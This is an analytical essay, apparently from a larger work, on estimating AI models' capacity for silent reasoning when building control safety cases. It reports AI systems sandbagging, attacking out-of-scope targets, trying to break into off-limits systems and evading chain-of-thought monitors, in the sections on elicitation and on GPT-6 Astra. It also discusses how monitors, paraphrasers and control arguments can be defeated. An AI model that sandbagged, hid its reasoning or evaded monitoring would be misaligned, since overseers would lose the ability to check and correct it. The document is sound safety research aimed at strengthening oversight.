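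Filler can help a model determine, for example, whether any three numbers in a list of fourteen add up to zero. There are 364 ways to choose three numbers, and each can be checked independently. A model with only one position to work in may not have room for all 364 checks. With a hundred positions, it can do a few checks at each and combine the results in a higher layer. Filler adds no layers, so it would help much less with a calculation in which each step needs the result of the previous one.

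A depth calculated for the longest text the model accepts already includes the few steps that longer text adds, so filler can't take an ordinary transformer past its stated depth. But filler can raise the model's score on a no-CoT test, which makes it another way for a model to do more with the same layers.

Early tests found no benefit from adding filler text before a model's answer. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023) replaced the chain of thought with dots, up to the same length, to test whether the extra computation mattered more than the words. *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (2024) reports that Claude 2 and GPT-3.5 did no better with filler than when they answered immediately on common question-answering and maths benchmarks. Models trained to use filler in that study, however, could match a chain of thought on certain tasks. The paper also cautions that filler, unlike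 written reasoning, should not be expected to let transformers solve problems that shallow circuits cannot.

Greenblatt found that recent frontier models, without any special training, benefit from both filler and repeated questions. Brauer and colleagues cite his result that Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy on questions with three linked steps rose from 18% to 34% when the prompt included a count to 300. They then tested two large open models on four kinds of question.

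| Question | Model | Without filler | With filler |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fact plus a given number | DeepSeek V3 | 54% | 72% |
| The sum of two facts | DeepSeek V3 | 21% | 24% |
| The sum of two facts | Kimi K2 | 27% | 36% |
| A letter in a name the model must recall | DeepSeek V3 | 61% | 70% |
| A letter in a name the model must recall | Kimi K2 | 69% | 75% |
| A short system of equations | DeepSeek V3 | 31% | 61% |
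| A short system of equations | Kimi K2 | 18% | 36% |

The logistic formula can roughly convert these gains into longer horizons. Filler multiplied DeepSeek V3's odds of solving the equations by about 3.5, so with *k* = 1 its horizon on such questions would be about 3.5 times as long. On sums of two facts, the same calculation gives a factor of only 1.2. Filler could therefore remove most of a safety case's fourfold margin or almost none of it, depending on the task.

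Filler's success on the equations is puzzling because each equation needs the result of the one before. Brauer and colleagues used the logit lens to translate DeepSeek V3's hidden states into tokens. Without filler, the intermediate values appeared one after another in successively higher layers at the answer position. With filler, they appeared in the same layer order but were spread across the dots. When the model wrote its reasoning out, each value appeared just before the place where the model wrote it. So filler seems to give the model's ordinary single pass more space, without turning it into a step-by-step derivation. The score may be higher because the extra positions let the model complete a step in fewer layers, so more steps fit into the same depth.

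The model also relies on what it stores at the filler dots. The researchers took pairs of questions with the same arithmetic but a different intermediate value and copied the cached activations at the dots from one question to the other. This changed the model's answer 35% of the time, and in 6% of cases the model gave the other question's answer. In a separate test, an automated method recovered intermediate values from the hidden states in 82% to 94% of cases, so this reasoning is at least partly readable even though it doesn't appear in the text. The researchers limit their claims to the tasks they tested, which were simple and split into clear steps.

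Baherwani and colleagues tested 13 frontier models on multiplication, nested arithmetic and counting the variables in a piece of code. Filler improved scores by up to 13 percentage points, but its effects were inconsistent. The researchers tried 17 kinds of filler on Qwen3-235B, and the kinds that hurt its multiplication most when the prompt had no worked examples helped most when it had five or ten. No filler helped the model with nested arithmetic, where its scores were already very low. A related model, Qwen3.5-397B, multiplied four-digit numbers correctly about 91% of the time without filler. Its accuracy fell to nearly zero when the filler was a list of animals or colours, largely because it stopped giving short answers.

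They also doubt that extra computation explains every gain. In one experiment, Qwen3-235B still multiplied better with filler even when the filler positions couldn't attend to the question, so the computation at those positions couldn't have been specific to that problem. Filler may change how the model spreads its attention or put it in a better state for answering.

More filler doesn't always improve scores. In the follow-up study, GPT-6 Astra's score on competition maths rose by 2 points with ten counting tokens and by 12 with 500, then levelled off. Its score on numerical questions about scheming fell by 14 points with ten counting tokens.

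A no-CoT test used in a safety case should include filler and repeated questions, and should try several versions of each. A deployed model produces plenty of text in its normal work, so a test that allows it only one token measures it under tighter constraints than it will have in deployment.

### Recall, estimated times and planning

Ward and colleagues acknowledge that some of the benchmark questions test recall as well as reasoning. A model that saw a problem during training may remember the answer, in which case we can't tell from its success whether it could have worked the answer out. The researchers don't release their datasets publicly, to keep them out of future training data, but this doesn't help with questions that were already public.

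Recall can also make models look worse than people expect. "What is the atomic number of tungsten plus the atomic number of carbon?" takes a person with a periodic table a few seconds. DeepSeek V3 got only 21% of such questions right without filler, although it usually knew the facts needed for the ones it missed. When it had filler and still answered incorrectly, Brauer and colleagues could often find both numbers in its hidden states, so in those cases it had retrieved the numbers but failed to add them.

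If recall inflates the horizon, it makes *C* look larger than it is, which is at least a safe error for a control argument. A developer should already have lowered *R* for any part of a harmful plan that the model could remember. Counting recall in both *C* and *R* makes the gap between them look narrower than it is. The developer may lose some permissions as a result, but the error doesn't make the case unsound.

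Errors in the human times are harder to dismiss. If Claude's estimates were all half the true figure, every model's real horizon would be twice the reported one, but the doubling time would be the same. A safety case depends on the horizon itself, so a correct trend isn't enough. When the researchers used only questions with measured human times, they got a doubling time of 349 days, close to the main result, but the 95% interval of 166 to 1,883 days is too wide to set an expiry date.

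The most important objection for control is that benchmark questions are self-contained and have right answers, whereas planning to get past safeguards requires deciding what to consider, guessing how people will react, and revising the plan. Some of the puzzles are closer to this kind of planning than the science questions are. In the Tower of London, which psychologists use to test planning, the solver must turn one arrangement of coloured balls on pegs into another, and every move changes which moves are possible next. GPT-5.5 solved 37% of these puzzles, and GPT-6 Astra solved 70%. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT time horizon* reports that even Astra has a horizon of only about 20 seconds on this benchmark alone. If harmful planning is similar, the three-minute figure for GPT-5.5 greatly overstates how much it can plan without written reasoning.

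But a real plan would also draw on knowledge of software, organisations and people, which a puzzle about coloured balls doesn't involve. The suite's benchmarks on strategic scheming are closer in subject to such a plan. On those, GPT-5.5 scored 68% when the answer was a number and 36% when it was open-ended. These results don't show which comparison is right, and nobody has yet timed people on realistic harmful plans and tested models on the same plans.

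Until someone does, a developer would do better to report a horizon for each type of task than a single average. The developer could then take *C* from the relevant type the model is best at. A single average would include the model's failures at KenKen puzzles, which lower its estimated capacity even though no plan on the developer's list is likely to involve such puzzles.

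## From a measured minimum to a defensible maximum

A test score gives only a lower bound on opaque reasoning, while a control argument needs an upper bound. The testers may have failed to elicit the model's full ability, or the model may have held back. The test questions may also have been unlike the planning that the developer is worried about. A test that removes written reasoning also can't measure what a model could do by hiding reasoning in innocent-looking text. Different evidence narrows each gap, but the developer first has to decide what success rate is low enough for a task to count as beyond the model's capacity.

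### Choosing a success rate

A 50% horizon can't serve as a ceiling because a model also solves some tasks well beyond it. The logistic formula for the horizon can be rearranged to give the task length *t* at any success rate *p*, where *h* is the 50% horizon and *k* is the slope of the curve:

*t* = *h* × ((1 − *p*)/*p*)<sup>1/*k*</sup>

One rough estimate for GPT-6 Astra has a 50% point of 18.7 minutes and a slope of 0.554 on the natural logarithm of human time. The formula then gives 18.7 × 0.25<sup>1/0.554</sup>, or about 1.5 minutes, at 80% success; 18.7 × 9<sup>1/0.554</sup>, or about 16 hours, at 10%; and about 1,250 hours, or around seven months of full-time work, at 1%.

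The last two figures are not credible. They are extrapolations that rest partly on invented scores of zero, which the researchers added because their suite had too few long tasks. Without the invented scores, the 80% point moves only from 1.5 minutes to one minute, but the 10% point moves from 16 hours to about 7,200 hours. The real data constrain the curve well for short tasks but almost not at all for long ones, so the curve can't supply a maximum.

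The slope is also shallow partly because the suite mixes very different tasks. A 10% success rate on such a mix doesn't necessarily mean that the model has a 10% chance of completing any particular long task.

It is better to base the success rate on how many attempts the model will get. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p* and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *N* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*N*</sup>. At 1% per attempt, 100 attempts give a 63% chance. To keep the chance below 5% over 1,000 attempts, *p* has to be below about 1 in 20,000. Failed attempts at silent planning may have no consequences for the model, since it can discard a bad plan without acting on it. Real attempts aren't fully independent, though, and a model that can't solve a problem may fail every time.

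The developer can then test at the chosen level without fitting a curve. If a model fails all of 300 representative ten-minute tasks, the developer can be 95% confident that its success rate on such tasks is below 1%. To be equally confident that the rate is below 1 in 20,000, the developer would need to see about 60,000 failures in a row. So 1% is a practical level to test, and the developer must rely on the margin, or on limiting how many attempts the deployment allows, to protect against rarer successes.

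### Weak elicitation

Ward and colleagues point out that answering immediately may be unfamiliar to models trained to reason at length, which would lower their scores. Redwood Research adds that a model told to answer immediately may not try hard to find the right answer. Small changes to the prompt can also affect scores. According to *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, Claude Opus 4.5's score on a set of competition maths problems rose from 45% to 51% when the prompt included filler. Even after trying many prompts, a tester can't know how the model would score with a different one.

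Fine-tuning is a stronger method. The tester trains the model on tasks similar to those in the test, giving it the right answers without the reasoning steps, and then tests it on new ones. Redwood Research worries that heavy fine-tuning may teach the model abilities it didn't have, so the test would overstate its capacity. But with too little training, the tester can't rule out sandbagging.

*The Depth Ceiling*, a study of planning, shows how much the choice of training can matter. Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026) gave models a map in which several paths of equal length lead out from one starting point. The model had to name the first stop on the path to a given destination before writing anything else. Nothing near the start distinguishes the right path from the others, so the model has to work through the links between the start and the destination. Each model trained on paths of a single length,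 and training rewarded only correct final answers.

Fine-tuned versions of GPT-4o and the open model Qwen3-32B learned to plan up to five steps. Models trained directly on paths of six, seven or eight steps never did better than guessing, but some models trained on five-step paths could handle up to eight. GPT-5.4, which the researchers couldn't fine-tune, managed seven steps after seeing examples in its prompt. Xu and colleagues contrast these results with earlier work by Saparov and colleagues, in which even small models planned at least 15 steps almost perfectly after training on a mix of short and long problems.

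For similar planning problems, a tester might record a limit of five steps, eight steps or at least 15, depending on the training. More training doesn't always bring out more ability. A tester who trained the model only on eight-step paths would have concluded that it couldn't plan eight steps, but training on easier paths would have shown that it could.

It isn't obvious which figure to use for *C*, the model's opaque reasoning capacity. Xu and colleagues take their results as some support for monitoring the chain of thought, because a model may be unable to use a long silent strategy until someone teaches it one. But a developer might do that by accident, since ordinary training also mixes easy and hard problems. The higher figure therefore seems safer for a control argument, unless the developer can show that the model won't receive comparable training.

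### Sandbagging

Sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, is especially hard to detect in a test without written reasoning, because the tester has no chain of thought to check for the decision to underperform. A model that can silently recognize a test probably needs little additional reasoning to decide to give a wrong answer.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) reports an exercise in which the UK AI Security Institute, working with FAR.AI and Anthropic, tested ways of detecting sandbagging (deliberate underperformance on tests). One team prepared five models, two of which did badly on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password. A second team had to identify those two. It classified only one of the five models correctly using transcripts, prompts and probes (simple classifiers that read a model's activations). When it could also train the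 models, it got two right.

This failed as detection, but training a model on a single correct example from the test restored the full performance of both sandbagging models. For one of them, the team ran out of time and got this result only in an analysis after the game. The same training sometimes improved honest models too, by ten percentage points in two cases, so the team still had trouble telling which models were sandbagging. A developer estimating *C* doesn't have to tell them apart, because it needs the score after training, whether the improvement came from hidden ability or new learning.

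That score can greatly overstate what the model was hiding. On a set of hacking challenges, training on one example repeated many times raised a sandbagging model's score by about 35 points, although the password raised it by only 13. Redwood Research worries about this kind of overstatement.

The exercise also showed that training on similar tasks may not be enough. One of the two models held back on many tests, and training it on one usually improved its scores on the others. The other model held back only on the hacking challenges, and training it on other tests made almost no difference to its hacking scores. A model that hid only its ability to plan around safeguards might therefore seem fully elicited after training on maths and puzzles. To rule this out, the developer has to train the model on the task of concern or something very close to it, which requires correct answers to use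 as examples.

Taylor and colleagues recommend this kind of training for now but warn that capabilities may be easier to elicit from password-locked models than from models that sandbag for their own reasons. Their two sandbagging models also came from the same base model, and the tests had clear right answers. *Exploration Hacking* (Jang, Falck and colleagues, 2026) found that models can be trained to resist elicitation by reinforcement learning. Training on demonstrations at least doesn't depend on the model trying the right actions itself.

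*Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026) describes a method that, instead of retraining a model, changes a few of its internal signals to match those of an honest reference model. In the models tested, it recovered hidden ability about as well as fine-tuning did. Because the model doesn't practise the task, the method should be less likely to teach it something new. But it needs a reference model known to be honest, and the paper leaves open where a developer would find one outside the laboratory.

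Trends across models provide a rough check on weak elicitation and sandbagging. If the no-CoT horizon doubles every 373 days, a model released a year after GPT-5.5 should have a horizon of about six minutes. If its measured horizon were one minute on the same questions, evaluators would have reason to suspect the test before concluding that progress had reversed. The check can't detect an error that affects every model equally, or a smaller shortfall, because each horizon estimate is uncertain. The trend also doesn't provide a ceiling, since a new model can land well above it, as Astra seems to have done.

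### Testing the feared ability directly

Even a fully elicited score on maths and puzzles may be a poor guide to harmful planning. The most direct remedy, from Schulz's safety case, is to run the usual tests of dangerous abilities without a chain of thought. But a model normally writes its plan down, and writing gives it somewhere to reason. The test then overstates what the model can do without written reasoning, an error that Schulz calls overshooting and that is safe when the aim is to set an upper limit.

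The path-finding test avoids the problem by requiring only the first stop. The model can't reliably name it without working out the route, and once it has the first stop, the rest is easy. Evaluators could test harmful planning similarly by describing a simulated deployment and its safeguards, offering several first moves of which only one leads to success, and accepting a single token as the answer. The wrong moves would have to look as promising as the right one, or the model could choose well without planning.

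Xu and colleagues' scoring method also suits a ceiling better than a 50% horizon does. They credited a model with planning at a given length if it did detectably better than guessing, by any margin. Their statistical threshold was strict, with a 1 in 100,000 chance of mistaking luck for ability in any one comparison. They also trained models to write out the steps, and those models solved 20-step paths after only 20 training updates. This shows that the models could do the task and were limited by having to do it silently.

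The results no longer show what frontier models can do. GPT-6 Astra correctly follows chains of up to ten lookups without written reasoning, although following a chain is a different task from choosing between paths. More fundamentally, a real deployment has many routes that nobody has listed, unlike a map with a few known ones. If evaluators test the model only on difficult plans, its failures don't show that it would miss an easier plan they hadn't thought of.

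*SchemeArena* (2026), which tests agents that can write freely, separately counts cases in which an agent takes a scheming action with no corresponding evidence in its chain of thought. Such a case can't give a value for *C*, because the agent may have reasoned silently or hardly needed to reason. It does show that the agent could take that action without alerting someone who read only its chain of thought. The developer should then cover the harm that action could cause with a safeguard that doesn't depend on the chain of thought.

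### Reasoning in text that looks innocent

All of these tests assume that the model's text is readable. If a model can hide reasoning steps in innocent-looking text, it can reason for much longer than a test without text would show. Ward and colleagues give this as another reason to call their figure a lower bound. Schulz thinks that, for a control argument, testers should give the model any help a prompt could provide, since a widely deployed model may come across the same information in its work.

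The main evidence on this point comes from paraphrasing tests, which check whether rewording the reasoning hurts performance. Redwood Research describes a demanding version in which another system rewrites the reasoning after every step, or every few steps, and removes anything without a clear meaning to people. For instance, it could replace a 20-digit number that doesn't come from anything earlier in the text with a random one. The rewording has to be frequent because a single rewording at the end would keep a readable conclusion without examining the steps that led to it.

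A drop in performance after rewording isn't proof of hidden reasoning. Redwood Research cites work by von Recum and colleagues in which rewording moderately reduced performance, partly because it removed expressions of doubt such as "maybe". Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview reports a different kind of test, in which researchers trained a base model on either original or paraphrased reasoning. Task performance was similar, which suggests that most of the useful content was in the ordinary meaning of the words.

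A model that passes could still use hidden reasoning on rare occasions. Redwood Research concedes that even very strong paraphrasing might not prevent a single serious act, such as a model copying its own weights. It expects paraphrasing to work better against sabotage that must be repeated many times to do damage, because spot checks could reveal that the model behaves differently when its reasoning is reworded. A weak paraphraser may also miss something important, while a strong one, perhaps a copy of the same model, might cooperate with the model it is supposed to check.

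Schulz also warns that a model trained with a paraphraser may adapt to it. He suggests training without one and adding it only afterwards. If performance doesn't drop, the developer has some reason to think the model doesn't depend on hidden meanings. Running the paraphraser constantly in deployment would take a lot of compute, because the model would have to reprocess its reasoning after each change.

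### Depth and test scores together

A depth bound doesn't depend on elicitation and, unlike a test score, it is a true maximum. But one model may accomplish much more than another with the same number of steps.

Path-finding again provides an example. Suppose each layer of a network can perform one operation on every point in a map at once. If each layer follows one more link, eight layers can trace a path of eight links. But if the first layer works out where two links lead from every point, the second can combine pairs of these results to cover four links, and the third can cover eight. Eight layers could then trace a path of 256 links, which is 32 times as long for the same depth.

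Models also do less than their depth allows. When Xu and colleagues added layers to their small network, it still couldn't discover how to plan four steps. Training seems to have limited the transformers they studied more than depth did.

Each measure still helps in interpreting the other. If a new model has the same depth as its predecessor but a much longer no-CoT horizon, its developer should check whether training improved or test questions leaked into the training data. If the depth has doubled and the horizon hasn't changed, the tests may have missed some of the model's capability, or the model may not yet have learned to use the extra layers. In that case the developer would be unwise to keep the old value of *C*, because further training could lengthen the horizon.

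Even together, the two can't give a bound in units of harmful planning. Multiplying depth by minutes per step would require a stable conversion rate, but the rate changes with training and the task. The developer has to use judgment, supported by direct tests, to set a ceiling from these measurements. The table shows what each kind of evidence can contribute.

| Evidence | What it supports | What would defeat it | When a developer can gather it |
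|---|---|---|---|
| Depth bound | A maximum number of unwritten steps in a row | A hidden channel the calculation left out, or text wrongly counted as readable | Before training |
| Trend across models | A forecast of *C* and a warning when a score is suspiciously low | A jump between generations, or an error shared by all the tests | Before training, then again with the new scores |
| No-CoT tests with varied prompts and filler | A minimum for *C* | For the minimum, leaked answers; for any ceiling drawn from it, a better prompt or sandbagging | During and after training |
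| The same tests after fine-tuning | A higher and safer estimate of *C* | Resistance to the training, selective sandbagging or badly chosen examples | After main training, before release |
| Direct tests of harmful planning without CoT | A claim that the model can't do the listed plans silently | An easier plan that nobody listed, or an unrealistic simulation | Before release, and after changes to permissions or safeguards |
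| Paraphrasing tests | A claim that text isn't carrying hidden steps | Rare use of hidden meanings, or a paraphraser that misses them | After training, with spot checks in deployment |

### How confident a developer can be

Since the ceiling depends on judgment, the safety case should state how confident its authors are in it. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, tried to do this for a small part of an argument that a model couldn't help with cyberattacks. All seven components of that part had to hold, so the developer would need 99.3% confidence in each to be 95% confident in the conclusion (0.993<sup>7</sup> ≈ 0.95). The researchers expected this to be very hard.

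The argument about opaque reasoning has four premises. One compares *C* with *R*, the least serial reasoning that a harmful plan requires, which is simple arithmetic once both figures are fixed. The uncertainty is in the other three, which concern *R*, *C*, and whether the monitor can read and catch what the model writes. If confidence in each of these is 90% and the doubts are independent, overall confidence is 0.9<sup>3</sup>, or 73%. Reaching 95% overall would take about 98.3% in each. Current evidence seems unlikely to justify that much confidence in a ceiling on *C*, because the choice of training examples alone can move a measured limit from five steps to 15.

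The doubts may not be independent, either. A model that can hide its abilities during a test may also be good at hiding meaning in its text, so both premises could fail together. Barrett, Fox and colleagues suggest that different arguments for the same claim might raise confidence in it. Depth and test scores don't straightforwardly do this, because a depth bound doesn't independently support the claim that *C* is below ten minutes. Fine-tuning and a method such as reference grafting come closer, since both try to recover the same hidden ability in different ways.

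A developer can also gain confidence by claiming a higher upper bound on *C*. Suppose, for illustration, that its experts are 80% sure that *C* is below ten minutes and 97% sure that it is below an hour. Using the hour makes the premise much more secure, but with a required margin of four, the safety case can then rely on the monitor only for plans that need at least four hours of reasoning, instead of 40 minutes. Harms from plans that need less go onto the list of those that require other safeguards.

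Barrett, Fox and colleagues found credible numbers hard to produce but thought that trying to produce them improved a safety case by exposing its weak points. They use the term "defeater" for a specific doubt that could overturn a claim, and they want people from outside the company to help look for defeaters. They would prioritize them by how likely each one is to be right, how much it would damage the argument and how much work it would take to resolve. For *C*, the lack of timed tests of harmful planning would rank high on the first two. Resolving it looks manageable, at least for short plans, because one skilled person could attempt 300 ten-minute exercises in 50 hours, although reliable times would need several people.

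## GPT-6 Astra and a jump between model generations

Suppose a developer wrote a control safety case in April 2026, around the release of GPT-5.5, and used that model's 50% horizon of three minutes as *C*, the model's opaque reasoning capacity. (A careful developer would have used a much lower success rate, but the published figures are for 50%.) The developer required a margin of four, and so relied on the monitor only for plans that needed at least 12 minutes of reasoning. At one doubling every 373 days, *C* would have taken about two years to reach 12 minutes. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra 133 days after GPT-5.5, and Astra's horizon is probably already past 12 minutes.

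### A model that passes too many of the tests

Ward and colleagues' follow-up, *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT time horizon*, puts Astra's 50% horizon between eight minutes and an hour, and probably between 15 and 40 minutes. The researchers ran Astra on 31 benchmarks with short answers and six with longer output. It did at least as well as GPT-5.5 on 33 of the 37, with an average gain of 19.5 percentage points.

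| Benchmark, without written reasoning | GPT-5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Abstract visual puzzles (ARC-AGI-1) | 28% | 92% |
| Harder visual puzzles (ARC-AGI-2) | 1% | 55% |
| Causal reasoning | 44% | 100% |
| Following a chain of lookups | 63% | 100% |
| Competition maths | 39% | 77% |
| Open-ended questions about scheming | 36% | 85% |
| Crosswords | 14% | 24% |
| Sudoku | 25% | 31% |
| Spotting sabotage from an agent's actions | 56% | 54% |

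The researchers see a clear improvement on tasks that require serial reasoning, the kind of reasoning that matters to a control argument. But the gains are uneven, and Astra still fails most of the sudoku and crossword questions.

High scores make a horizon hard to estimate, because the fit depends on long tasks that the model mostly fails. Astra scored 98% or more on ten benchmarks, compared with four for GPT-5.5, and the suite has very few long tasks. The curve fitted to the real short-answer results alone crosses 50% at 2.5 hours. When the researchers repeated the fit on random samples of the data, the median was 7.2 hours, and the 95% interval ran from 13 minutes to far beyond the length of any task in the suite.

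They therefore invented ten more benchmarks of 500 questions each, with human times from two to 96 hours, and assumed that Astra would score zero on all of them. They chose ten to balance the ten that Astra had saturated. This brought the estimate down to 18.7 minutes, but other choices give very different estimates.

| Data used for the fit | Astra's 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| Real short-answer benchmarks, without the saturated ones | 9.2 minutes |
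| Real short-answer benchmarks plus ten invented ones | 18.7 minutes |
| The same, plus the benchmarks with longer output | 25.4 minutes |
| Real short-answer benchmarks plus three invented ones, at 4, 8 and 16 hours | 43 minutes |
| Real short-answer benchmarks plus one invented one, at 32 hours | 1.6 hours |
| Real short-answer benchmarks only | 2.5 hours |

(The figures for one and three invented benchmarks are medians over random samples, and the others are single fits.)

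Critics in the online discussion objected that the estimate depended mostly on the invented zeros. One said that, judging from the real data, they would not be surprised if Astra solved 60% of tasks that take people two to four hours. This critic would have concluded only that Astra has no well-defined horizon, and that if it had one, it would be above eight minutes. The researchers replied that Astra still does badly on some short puzzles, so a suite with longer versions of those puzzles would plausibly include some zeros. They conceded that the method was "not super principled" and that the real fix is to add more long tasks.

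The critics seem right about the upper end of the range. Spotting sabotage is the only real short-answer task that takes people more than half an hour, and its results don't clearly support either side. Astra caught about half the sabotage, which is hard to reconcile with a score of zero on everything slightly longer. But Astra did no better than GPT-5.5, so this task provides no evidence of a jump in long reasoning.

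The lower end of the estimate is firmer. Removing the saturated benchmarks excludes many of Astra's best results, and the estimate is still three times GPT-5.5's. But a control argument requires a firm upper end, and here the upper end depends on scores that nobody has measured.

The follow-up also suggests a comparison in which the jump disappears, but this comparison is weak evidence of whether Astra improved. Astra's median horizon across the sixteen benchmarks that each allow a usable estimate is two to three minutes, about the same as GPT-5.5's overall figure. Those sixteen again exclude the benchmarks that Astra saturated, and the comparison sets a median over separate benchmarks against a single fit to all of them.

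### How far above the trend

On the earlier trend, a model released 133 days after GPT-5.5 would have had a horizon of about 3.8 minutes. An increase from 3 minutes to between 15 and 40 minutes is 5- to 13-fold, or 2.3 to 3.7 doublings. At 373 days per doubling, an increase of that size would take about 870 to 1,390 days. Ward and colleagues had estimated that horizons would reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade.

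Uncertainty about the trend doesn't remove the gap. Even with the lowest horizon in the range, eight minutes, and the fastest doubling time in the confidence interval, 167 days, the rise should have taken about 236 days.

The horizon estimate for GPT-5.5 is very uncertain, and its interval of 0.84 to 62 minutes contains all of Astra's likely range. But both models answered largely the same questions, so an error in the human times would move both estimates in the same direction and couldn't explain why one model scores 44% on causal reasoning and the other 100%.

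The researchers treated the two models differently in two ways. They added the invented zeros only for Astra, and doing the same for GPT-5.5 would probably have lowered its horizon and made the jump look larger. They also gave Astra a new prompt telling it to answer from immediate recall, without planning or checking. They doubt that the prompt matters much, but it might have raised GPT-5.5's scores too, which would make the jump smaller. Rerunning GPT-5.5 with the same prompt would show whether it does.

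The UK AI Security Institute made its own estimate, using only competition mathematics. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports the institute's figures as 30.9 minutes for Astra and 3.6 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol, the OpenAI model released between GPT-5.5 and Astra. This is an 8.6-fold increase, or 3.1 doublings. Greenblatt's *Measuring no CoT math time horizon (single forward pass)* (2025) had found a doubling time of about nine months for mathematics, and at that rate the increase would take about 850 days. GPT-5.6 Sol's figure also suggests that the jump came with Astra rather than building up over several releases.

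The institute cautioned that its testing time was short and that Astra may have seen some of the problems in training, which would inflate the estimate. The follow-up's own competition maths questions give a similar horizon of 15 to 24 minutes, depending on the method. Both results could still be inflated in this way, because old competition problems are widely available.

New questions are a better check. In one informal test, the tester wrote 24 questions that each link several facts, and had Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol answer each one at least 20 times without written reasoning. One series asks for the chemical element whose atomic number equals the number of letters in an inventor's surname. A capital city's airport is named after the inventor, and each successive version identifies that city less directly.

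| How the question identifies the city | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| By name | 30% | 100% |
| As the last capital down the Danube | 0% | 70% |
| As the last capital down the longest river through Ulm | 4% | 62% |
| The same, with "the birth city of Albert Einstein" for Ulm | 0% | 20% |

By the tester's rough summary, Astra can link four or five facts where GPT-5.6 Sol could link two or three. Contamination is therefore unlikely to explain the whole jump. The tester also thinks a person who knew the facts could answer any of these questions in under two minutes, so a model's average time horizon is a poor measure of its ability at a particular kind of reasoning.

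This ability doesn't rise steadily from one release to the next, either. Redwood Research found that Claude Opus 4 did better than its successor, Opus 4.5, answering 31% of two-step questions and 7% of three-step ones correctly. Gemini 3 Pro answered 60% and 34%. A developer that assumes smooth growth in *C* can therefore overestimate or underestimate it.

### What happened to the written reasoning

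A larger *C* threatens a control argument even if the model's text is as readable as before. Astra's text also became less useful to a monitor, which weakens the argument's fourth premise, that the monitor can read and catch whatever reasoning the model writes down.

OpenAI measured this by having a second model answer questions about Astra's behavior, such as whether a hint had influenced Astra's answer. The second model saw Astra's chain of thought, its actions, or both. When it saw only the chain of thought, it generally did worse on Astra than on GPT-5.6 Sol. Most of the gap arose because Astra wrote shorter chains of thought, some nearly empty, which often left out or weakened the evidence. Most of the gap closed when Astra wrote more.

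OpenAI concludes that Astra seems to need written reasoning less and to produce less of it. Redwood's researchers feared this would happen as models became able to do more without writing out their reasoning. Two of the test settings are more worrying because the gap remained even when Astra wrote at length. In those settings, a change introduced by the testers shifted Astra's answers, but the reason given in its chain of thought looked independent of that change.

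Monitors given only the actions did better on Astra than on its predecessor, although OpenAI traced part of that improvement to flaws in the tests. Monitors given both the actions and the chain of thought generally did worse on Astra.

Astra also has much more control over what it writes in its chain of thought. OpenAI tested this by giving models exam-style problems with an instruction about how to write their reasoning, such as using only lowercase letters or avoiding certain words. In chains of thought of 750 to 1,250 tokens, Astra complied 60.9% of the time, GPT-5.6 Sol 16.1% and GPT-5.5 1.7%. In a similar test, the AI Security Institute measured 93% for Astra and 48% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and found that control weakens considerably over longer reasoning. A model that can follow harmless instructions like these may also be able to leave things out of its reasoning.

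The institute could generally understand Astra's reasoning, but found it more compressed than earlier models' reasoning, with more unclear phrases. In some long simulated tasks, up to 80% of the reasoning summaries that OpenAI provides to users were missing. A customer's monitor that depends on those summaries would have had little reasoning to check in those tasks.

When OpenAI instructed Astra to hide what it was doing, the model evaded some monitors more successfully than GPT-5.6 Sol had. OpenAI also admits that if Astra tried to sandbag covertly, "we would likely be unable to catch it reliably". OpenAI reached this conclusion by telling the model to underperform, so the result isn't evidence that Astra sandbags unasked. But it means a developer can't treat a low score from a model like Astra as a ceiling on *C* without first training the model on the task.

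OpenAI found no sign that Astra can conceal reasoning it needs inside ordinary, unrelated text, so it expects the risk of evasion to be largely limited to tasks that Astra can do without a chain of thought. If this is right, monitoring the chain of thought still protects against plans that need long reasoning. That protection depends on the gap between *C* and *R*, however, and *C* has probably just risen by a factor of five or more.

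OpenAI's case for releasing Astra relies mainly on the model's behaviour. According to the company's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra is less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate security and safety restrictions. In a simulation of 54,218 internal coding tasks, OpenAI's monitor flagged 34 of Astra's responses as seriously misaligned, compared with 73 of GPT-5.6 Sol's. However, OpenAI judged misalignment by reading the chain of thought, so a model that reveals less there could get fewer flags for the same behaviour.

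Tests that measure only actions avoid this problem, and some of them also favour Astra. In one, the models worked on very difficult security problems while an off-limits system was within reach. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to break into that system in 59.6% of runs, and Astra never did. But in the AI Security Institute's simulated security tasks, Astra attacked out-of-scope targets in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't specify whether it could use the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they more clearly ruled it out.

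Apollo Research, which also tested Astra before release, warned that low rates of misbehaviour were weak evidence because the model's reasoning so often included statements that it might be in a test. At the highest reasoning effort setting, about half of the samples included such statements.

Good behaviour is a sensible reason to worry less about Astra, but a control argument can't count it as evidence.

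### Why the jump happened

Two days before the release, the news site The Information reported that Astra used "recurrent depth", another name for looping. Hashim (2026), in *What’s neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, quotes Greenblatt as saying that this, if true, "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date". OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, soon responded that the company is committed to keeping its models' chains of thought interpretable, according to Kahn (2026) in *Why are AI safety experts alarmed by reports OpenAI's Astra model uses "recurrent depth"?*.

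Pachocki also said that the computation depth of OpenAI's present frontier models, including Astra, is "within a factor of two of GPT-4", according to *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?*, an analysis posted the day after the first report. Its author finds this broadly reassuring, since 32 layers run twice should be no harder to monitor than 64 layers run once, and guesses that Astra makes three or four loops.

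"Within a factor of two" covers anything from half of GPT-4's depth to double it. If an earlier model was at the bottom of that range and Astra is at the top, Astra would be four times as deep as that model. The statement also doesn't clearly exclude cache sharing between loops, because it could refer only to the depth for one token.

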